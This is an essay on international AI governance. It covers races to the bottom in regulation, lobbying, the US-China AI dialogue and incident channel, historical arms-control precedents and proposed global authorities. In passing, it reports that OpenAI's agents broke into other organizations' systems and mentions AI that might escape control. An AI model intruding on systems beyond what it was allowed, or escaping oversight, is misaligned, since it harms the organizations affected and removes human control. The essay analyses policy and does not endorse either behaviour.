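In *AI Regulation* (2025), Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold examine how governments compete over AI rules while companies try to influence them, and warn of races to the bottom. A government that regulates too little exposes its people to harm, and one that regulates too much may drive companies elsewhere. Companies can also use regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging their business so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply to it. The three expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but think differing interests and high stakes will keep the world largely fragmented.

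In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. This is the best-known threat of its kind. Within days, he said the company had no plans to leave. The threat was not very credible because Europe has hundreds of millions of potential customers, but officials could not be sure that OpenAI would stay.

Governments can also make it harder for companies to leave. On November 20 Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If he enforces them, those companies will have less power to demand favorable rules at home by threatening to build elsewhere, and other countries will gain little by offering weak rules to attract them. Trump's purpose was to keep construction in the United States, but a strong government can evidently weaken a race to the bottom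 without any agreement with its rivals.

Capture is the danger that companies will shape the rules meant to control them. Chatham House notes that the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Spending alone doesn't prove influence, since companies lobby more when a government proposes more rules. Chatham House thinks regulators are at a further disadvantage because they often depend on developers to tell them what AI models can do. Lobbying may also lead to stricter laws, since, according to the Just Security article, large companies sometimes ask for regulation partly because it will cost smaller competitors more.

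The attempt to ban state AI laws is probably the best American example of an argument about China serving a domestic purpose. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose to China without a ten-year moratorium on these laws. The moratorium would also have freed companies from the AI laws of fifty states, whatever China did. Supporters may have been sincere about both. But China was not offering companies a similar moratorium, so the United States did not need one to match it.

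This case complicates the idea that a higher authority prevents races to the bottom. The federal government is a common power over the American states, and many of its members tried to use that power to stop the states from raising their standards. A global authority could do the same to countries if the most powerful members or companies controlled it. An authority that set only minimum standards would avoid this, provided it had no power to stop countries from exceeding them.

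### Whether deregulation would help the country that does it

A government might cite a rival sincerely and still be mistaken about its own interests. Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions, all of them false: that speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the lead brings more security than the lost oversight would have.

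Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models, from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, as evidence that leads do not last. However, models with similar scores can be many months apart, and in 2026 Amodei still put the American lead at six to twelve months. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI had begun to speed up its own development. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger against the hope that a country can deregulate once and stay ahead for years than against the value of a short lead.

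A safety rule slows a country down more if it delays work on later models than if it only delays releases. Suppose a law requires 60 days of outside testing before a model's release but lets the developer work on the next model meanwhile. Every model then reaches customers 60 days late, but the delay does not grow. Amodei proposes instead that developers be forbidden to use a new model to help build its successor for 60 to 90 days. Those delays can add up. Over four generations they could reach eight to twelve months, about as long as Amodei estimates the lead over China to be. His rule would therefore be much harder for one country to adopt alone.

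Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment and speed up innovation. He thinks environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, for example, though governments also subsidized electric cars heavily, so the standards weren't the only cause. One review he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is enough for his argument, which requires only that rules cost a country less than the harm they prevent, even if they don't make it richer.

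He argues that deregulation fails even on national security grounds, although his title suggests a trap in which each country's deregulation leaves all of them less secure. If a country is safer with strong rules whatever its rivals do, it is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and its government needs better advice more than a sovereign above it. If he is wrong about how much a country loses by adopting the rules, governments may be right to fear adopting them alone, and then they have reason to seek an agreement.

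### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and started a new one within their trade negotiations in September 2026. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes China's commerce ministry on the first meeting, which Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led in New York. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They still sounded far apart in public. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

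Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House had promised the next meeting would take place by November. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

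OpenAI's agents have broken into other organizations' systems. If an American agent accidentally got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A direct channel would give them a way to try. It would reduce the distrust that Hobbes called diffidence, though a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to lie.

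The planned US-China AI incident channel would need domestic rules in both countries before it could work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree which ones to pass on. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists similar questions about what to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report. A California state senator told the account that California could go first if Washington moved slowly. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

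Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text of the new agreement, nobody can say which actions count as major, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a human had made a decision or merely approved a machine's. Both armed forces also want the speed that AI offers.

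In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On November 20 he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He still wants to preserve that lead, and he told Fox News that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". His change of position shows that a leader can believe his country is in a race and still want some common limits.

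It is unclear whether the formal exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as November 27 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. In the Caixin article, Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would be their first to address falling safety standards directly.

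A binding agreement of that kind faces serious obstacles. Chatham House thinks the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on companies it could regulate by itself, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. Analysts disagree about how America's lead affects the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to talk, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He says September's modest results may be near the limit of what the two countries can now agree on.

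## Historical cases of international control over dangerous technology

Governments were making agreements to limit dangerous technologies long before AI. If states restrain themselves only under a higher power, as the Hobbesian argument holds, agreements made without one should have failed.

### The atomic bomb and world government

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people concluded that separate countries could no longer keep anyone safe. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. In February 1947 five American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which wanted a world government to prevent atomic war. That August, more than 50 organizations from 24 countries met in Montreux, Switzerland. In 1949 California's legislature called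 on Congress to amend the Constitution so that the United States could join a world federation.

Their reasoning was close to Sætra's, since no state could protect its people from atomic bombs. But no country gave up its sovereignty, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This counts against the view that atomic war was certain without a world government, though it doesn't show that the world was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it for the 81 years to 2026.

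### The Baruch Plan

Officials in Washington worked on a narrower idea, an international owner for the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace it from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who warned Roosevelt of a coming arms race in 1944, to a March 1946 report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone could not work, partly because inspectors and governments would argue endlessly about which activities were peaceful. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the dangerous work itself. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so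 that no country would be left with all of them if the Authority collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in a speech on June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security and license all others, and its inspectors would have free access. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over these penalties, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.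 Baruch said that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon, which is close to Hobbes's view of covenants.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch also changed the order of events. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything important. The United States could then have abandoned the process with little loss, which in effect gave it a hidden veto even though the plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its open one.

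Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and then trust the Soviet Union not to build any. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk, which is the difficulty Hobbes saw in any agreement between people without a ruler.

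Delegates received Baruch's speech warmly but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The journalist Kihss (1946) reported that the commission approved the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust had deepened in early 1946 after a Soviet spy ring, a missed deadline for Soviet troops to leave Iran and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of that year the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Soviet leaders were also interested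 in propaganda. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

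Some critics at the time saw that abolishing the veto would change little. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Baruch's Authority had no army, so punishing the Soviet Union would have meant persuading other great powers to fight it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on a technique that did not exist, "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which its advisers hoped would leave the fuel able to run a power plant but hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticized the idea as soon as the report became public, and it never worked. Governments would take a similar risk by signing an AI treaty that depended on tamper-proof chips before anyone had shown that such chips could resist a determined state.

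The episode supports the claim that two powers that distrust each other may fail to restrain themselves by agreement. But it is also the best evidence against the Hobbesian remedy, because the same distrust kept them from setting up an authority.

### Agreements without a sovereign

The UN dissolved its commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957, as much weaker than the body Baruch wanted. The essay suggests that for AI too, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

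The IAEA's main task comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which about 190 states have joined. Because every new nuclear state risked making war or an accident more likely, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections. In return they got help with nuclear power and a promise from the five recognized nuclear states to pursue disarmament. The IAEA checks nuclear material and can report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. In June 2025, its board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and the United States joined in nine days later, but neither was acting for the agency.

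In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of the difference, since many countries had no use for a bomb or relied on an ally's. Inspectors also missed a lot, including an Iraqi program that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. And the treaty barely restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined stockpiles grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

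The United States and the Soviet Union eventually restrained each other without a higher authority to enforce their agreement. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases, and for 13 years each kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The only penalty for cheating was that the other side would withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The treaty was in force for 31 years, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that states need a sovereign to restrain them.

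Countries can regulate civil aviation together without much trust, because each can restrict foreign airlines' access to its airports. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments agree on common safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national regulators but cannot ground an airline. In 2021 the United States found that Mexico's regulator fell short of those standards, and it barred Mexican airlines from adding American routes until Mexico fixed the problems in 2023. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of that improvement came from better aircraft. States also had little reason to cheat, because lax standards could keep their airlines out of foreign airports.

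The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Each country would benefit if the others gave up CFCs, whether or not it did so itself. Members first agreed to halve their use by the end of the century, and later agreed to stop altogether. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund.

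Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in certain products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Suppose a country saves 2 units by continuing to use CFCs but loses 0.1 units in trade for every country that has joined. It does better outside the treaty if there are fewer than 20 members, and better inside if there are more than 20. The trade restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. The first members needed some other reason to join. The United States had one because it expected large health benefits and its biggest producer, DuPont, was developing substitutes.

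Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check for violations independently by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

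### Biological weapons and the climate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, which could start uncontrollable epidemics. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory.

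Climate agreements have failed for different reasons, since governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well from how much fuel they burn. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries promised to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty, as Canada did. The United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports its progress, and nobody can punish it for falling short. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024. They would probably have risen further without these agreements, but the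 premise that states cannot restrain themselves fits climate much better than it fits ozone.

### The one option with strong precedent

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager sort ways of governing technology by who enforces the rules (professional groups, national governments or international bodies) and by the stage at which the rules apply (development, spread or use). For militarily important technology, they find only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, which they call NPT+ after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under NPT+, a few powers keep the technology and prevent others from getting it, follow some rules about its use, and compensate everyone else with a share of the benefits.

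They give several reasons why such a regime is easier to create than others. It lets the strongest states keep their advantage. Cheating matters less, because the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Governments can also track goods that cross borders more easily than they can monitor activity inside a rival's laboratories.

The finding rests largely on ruling out cases. None of the 42 listed agreements since 1868 put verified limits on how major powers developed a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ban on biological weapons does not qualify because the great powers had nuclear weapons instead, and British analysts at the time thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted where states could put weapons, not what they could develop, and few people thought weapons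 in space would be useful. The 1972 treaty on missile defense limited systems that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' list of 42 treaties is rough. It counts the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement to allow inspection flights, among the 20 with no provision for verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also fits their argument less well than they suggest. International inspectors visit sites in the United States and Russia as well as in weaker countries, and by 2023 members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the great powers had better weapons, as with biological weapons. But if technologies with substitutes do not count, nuclear weapons may be almost the only case left for testing the claim, and the lack of a precedent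 is then weak evidence that verified limits on AI are impossible.

### What the successes had in common

Four conditions help explain why some of these efforts did better than others:

| Case | Could others see violations? | Few essential suppliers? | Cheap substitute? | Support from great powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes |
| Aviation safety | Yes, through audits and crashes | Yes, for large aircraft | Not needed | Yes |
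| Nuclear non-proliferation | Usually | Yes | In part, through alliances | Yes |
| Climate | Mostly | No | Only recently | On and off |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | Yes, at the start |
| Baruch Plan | Probably | Yes | No | Only from the United States |

The ozone treaty had great-power support, substitutes for the banned chemicals, and violations that other countries could detect. The ban on biological weapons also had great-power support, and states had a substitute for the weapons, but nobody could see violations, and the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, cheated on a huge scale. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons might have made violations visible, but it required the Soviet Union to accept American terms.

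Researchers disagree about how AI compares on these points. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics object that AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, mostly in private hands, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object that states control. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, because we can learn from understanding why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

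Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than violations of a nuclear one. Large data centers are difficult to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that inspectors can count stored explosives without making them less useful, whereas a digital weapon loses most of its value once a rival has examined it. Hatz adds that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and that anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it. Better software also makes any limit on chips less effective. If the computing power needed for a given system halves every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in three years. Even so, Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, concludes that verification could become about as manageable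 as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Inspectors must also find a violation early enough for someone to stop it. If a secret project needs eight months to produce a dangerous system and other countries need three months to respond, inspectors have five months to discover it. Baruch reasoned the same way about a stolen nuclear plant, but he had a reasonable estimate of how long a bomb would take to build, and nobody has such an estimate for superintelligence.

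The small number of suppliers is the feature of AI most favorable to international control. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make a large share of the chips themselves. But the United States currently uses this concentration mainly to restrict China's access to chips, and China is building its own supply chain in response. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would have the same objection to a treaty that froze the American lead in chips.

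Whether AI has a cheap substitute depends on what a country wants it for. Most businesses can manage with a model somewhat weaker than the best, so a limit on the most powerful systems might do them little harm, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage has no substitute. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that additional nuclear weapons add little value once a country has enough to retaliate after an attack, which made it easier for the superpowers to agree on limits. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

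The United States and China would have to both support and submit to any serious agreement. Boudreaux thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries out, and that no similar understanding about AI exists yet. AI also has no equivalent of Hiroshima, since the security incidents of 2026 alarmed companies and governments but did not show everyone what a catastrophe would look like. The prospects are better than in 1946 in two respects. Washington and Beijing know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and private companies do most AI development, so governments can enforce an agreement against them through ordinary courts and fines.

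### Dominant powers and a small set of cases

A Hobbesian could reply that most of these regimes had a kind of sovereign. The United States and the Soviet Union protected countries that gave up nuclear weapons and threatened those that did not. The United States had similar power over foreign airlines and CFC producers because they wanted access to its airports and consumers. If powerful states did the enforcing, the cases would show only that weaker parties obey stronger ones.

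For smaller countries this is largely right, and it makes non-proliferation a worrying model. If two countries controlled AI, all the others would depend on their goodwill, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think there is probably no way to avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots under NPT+. But the reply does not explain how the strongest states came to restrain themselves. Nobody could force the Soviet Union to admit American inspectors to its missile bases. The ozone treaty was not imposed by one power either, since European governments were at first the main opponents of deep cuts and had to be persuaded. A race between the United States and China is a race between equals, so the missile treaty of 1987 is a better guide to it than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the missile treaty limited weapons that both sides already understood, and neither could have won the Cold War by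 secretly keeping a few.

Six cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters most. Even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the table contains at most six of them. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion. Including more failed disarmament talks would make agreements without a sovereign look less effective, while including the Antarctic Treaty, which has kept a continent free of military bases since 1961, would make them look more effective. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock, such as a different president, might have changed the result. The record is also biased towards success, because historians can count only discovered violations. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden for most of two decades, and a similar program could be hidden today under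 a treaty that seems to be working.

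## Proposed global authorities and the objections to central power

Besides a treaty with inspectors, people have proposed arrangements for AI ranging from a panel of scientists that advises governments to a police force that watches everyone on Earth. The table orders the proposals by how much power they would centralize.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks | Who enforces | Claim it depends on |
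|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Each government | Independent experts | Nobody | Harm crosses borders, and governments may misjudge it |
| Overlapping institutions | Many bodies, each on its own subject | Depends on the body | Mostly each state at home | Cross-border harms are too varied for one institution |
| Certification of countries | An international standards body | Its auditors | Other countries, through trade | Competition lowers standards, but governments care more about trade |
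| Inspection agency | The states that sign its treaty | International inspectors | States, acting on its reports | States would keep an agreement if they could check on one another |
| Treaty halting the most advanced work | A coalition led by the United States and China | A technical body, helped by national intelligence | The members, by force if necessary | Nobody can yet build superintelligence safely |
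| Single joint project | The project's governing council | Its members | The members, which ban all rival projects | Separate developers would race whatever they had agreed |
| Global policing | A world authority | Surveillance of everyone | A world police force | A few people could cause a catastrophe by themselves |

### Advice and overlapping bodies

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve three-year terms, independent of any government or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the world's 40 or more AI frameworks and guidelines were inconsistent and rarely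 tested for effectiveness, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

Even a scientific panel with no power over governments could slow a race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds a superintelligence because it fears a Chinese one more. If scientists it trusted persuaded it that its own project was the greater danger, it would hold back without being forced. But that trust is fragile. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need governments to accept them without influencing them, and that they decline when they lose this balance.

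Many people once hoped for a single institution with wider powers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Some would assess the science, and others would set standards, spread the benefits or deal with security threats. Climate policy already works like this, with treaties, a scientific panel, development funds and networks of cities.

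Parts of such a complex for AI already exist. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024, though *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the treaty does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). Washington and Beijing also have a dialogue, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls an "AI" one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

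### Certification and inspection

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries, much as aviation auditors examine a country's regulator, which in turn oversees the airlines. To earn a certificate, a country would have to enforce minimum safety rules on its developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI that was developed in uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The plan covers only civilian AI.

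This design is meant to stop governments from weakening their rules to attract developers, because those developers would then lose their foreign customers. It would have the least effect on the countries that matter most. NDTV reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Few governments would dare shut out American AI products, and American companies design most of the chips that members would withhold.

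One proposed agency would inspect and audit any AI laboratory's projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for such an agency, an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments could do all of this without giving anyone power to compel them, and that may be enough if the race is an assurance game.

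### A halt, a joint project and a world police

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In November 2025 the institute published a draft treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 20 times as many. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, so nobody could easily break the ban using a group of chips small enough to avoid monitoring.

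The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, which is much harder to check than the number of chips. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. The United States and China would have no sovereign above them, because each would rely on the other and its allies for enforcement, but together they would look much like a sovereign to everyone else. The drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

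Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that countries build advanced AI in a single international consortium and ban it everywhere else. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers had wanted something similar for dangerous nuclear work. In Gan's model, companies go much more slowly when they maximize their joint payoff, which suggests why a consortium might help. But the consortium would own the world's only advanced AI, so whoever controlled its council would have the advantage that the members had stopped competing for.

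The philosopher Nick Bostrom went furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, and humanity has not drawn one so far. He argues that if the urn contains one, the world could probably survive it only with much better policing of individuals, much better governance of states, or both. To show what the policing might require, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI and human officers watch for anyone building a forbidden weapon. Bostrom stresses how easily a government could abuse such a system, and he does not recommend building it now.

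The race-to-the-bottom argument concerns states and a few large companies, so it does not call for policing individuals. That could change if better software let people build dangerous AI with only a few chips. An agency that began by inspecting a few dozen data centers would then have to search ordinary offices or admit it could no longer enforce its rules.

### Islands of regulation

Coeckelbergh himself raised a doubt about the Hobbesian argument in 2024. He pointed out that governments were already regulating AI through measures such as the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's rules on generative AI, so the situation might be less bleak than Hobbes's state of nature even without a world government. He accepts that this defuses the Hobbesian version of the argument but thinks it leaves the moral one intact. European rules may make the world less nasty for Europeans, but such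 "islands of regulation" do nothing for people elsewhere. He concludes that justice, equality and inclusion require a global framework even if there is no race to the bottom "everywhere and for everyone".

Two of his three examples of AI regulation have since weakened, because Trump revoked Biden's executive order and the EU postponed part of its AI Act. But other governments have added rules, so he still has grounds to doubt that states with no ruler above them will abandon regulation altogether.

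Whether justice calls for an authority with power over states depends on why people are unprotected. Suppose a bank refuses loans because of a biased AI system, in a country with no AI law and nobody trained to examine the system. That country needs money, experts and perhaps a model law to copy. If a foreign company sells a version of its product there with weaker safeguards than the one it sells in Europe, the company's home government could require exports to meet the same standard. Cooperation is enough in both cases, but not when a neighboring government refuses to stop building a system that might escape control.

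Coeckelbergh's moral argument can therefore establish duties to help other countries and not to export harm. To justify compulsion, it also needs the premise that some states will keep endangering others unless somebody stops them, which is the part of the Hobbesian argument he thought he did not need.

A legal duty has the same limits. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even while scientists disagree about how likely that is. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm might be irreversible. If they are right, governments have another reason to cooperate, but there is still no authority that can force them to.

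Coeckelbergh later found Hobbes more useful. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), he worries that moral arguments are unlikely to succeed when politics is "increasingly deaf to morality, empathy, and respect". One could then tell nationalists that unrestrained competition will leave their own countries worse off, and propose a global contract with a few minimal rules. He suggests that Sætra's argument for world government could support this, and that combining moral and self-interested reasons may be the most realistic approach.

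The argument from self-interest has had some success since then. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. That same week he agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. Fear of a common danger moved him towards a contract, but he still rejected a global authority. Coeckelbergh's article moves from contract to authority without explaining why the contract would need a body above its members.

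### Tyranny without a rival

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a single power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and the "graveyard of freedom", then eventually collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. Lu (2006) explains in *World Government* that Kant preferred a federation of republics that would protect each member's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state. He still regarded a world republic of free and equal citizens as the ideal. He objected to a universal monarch, which is a fair description of Hobbes's sovereign on a global scale.

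The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a world government could become totalitarian and stay that way. In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, he argued that totalitarian states have tended to soften when new leaders could see that freer countries were richer and stronger. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbors. Nobody could flee from it, and no foreign army could defeat it. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. AI probably strengthens his argument, because it could do the work of the many informers and police officers that dictators have needed until now.

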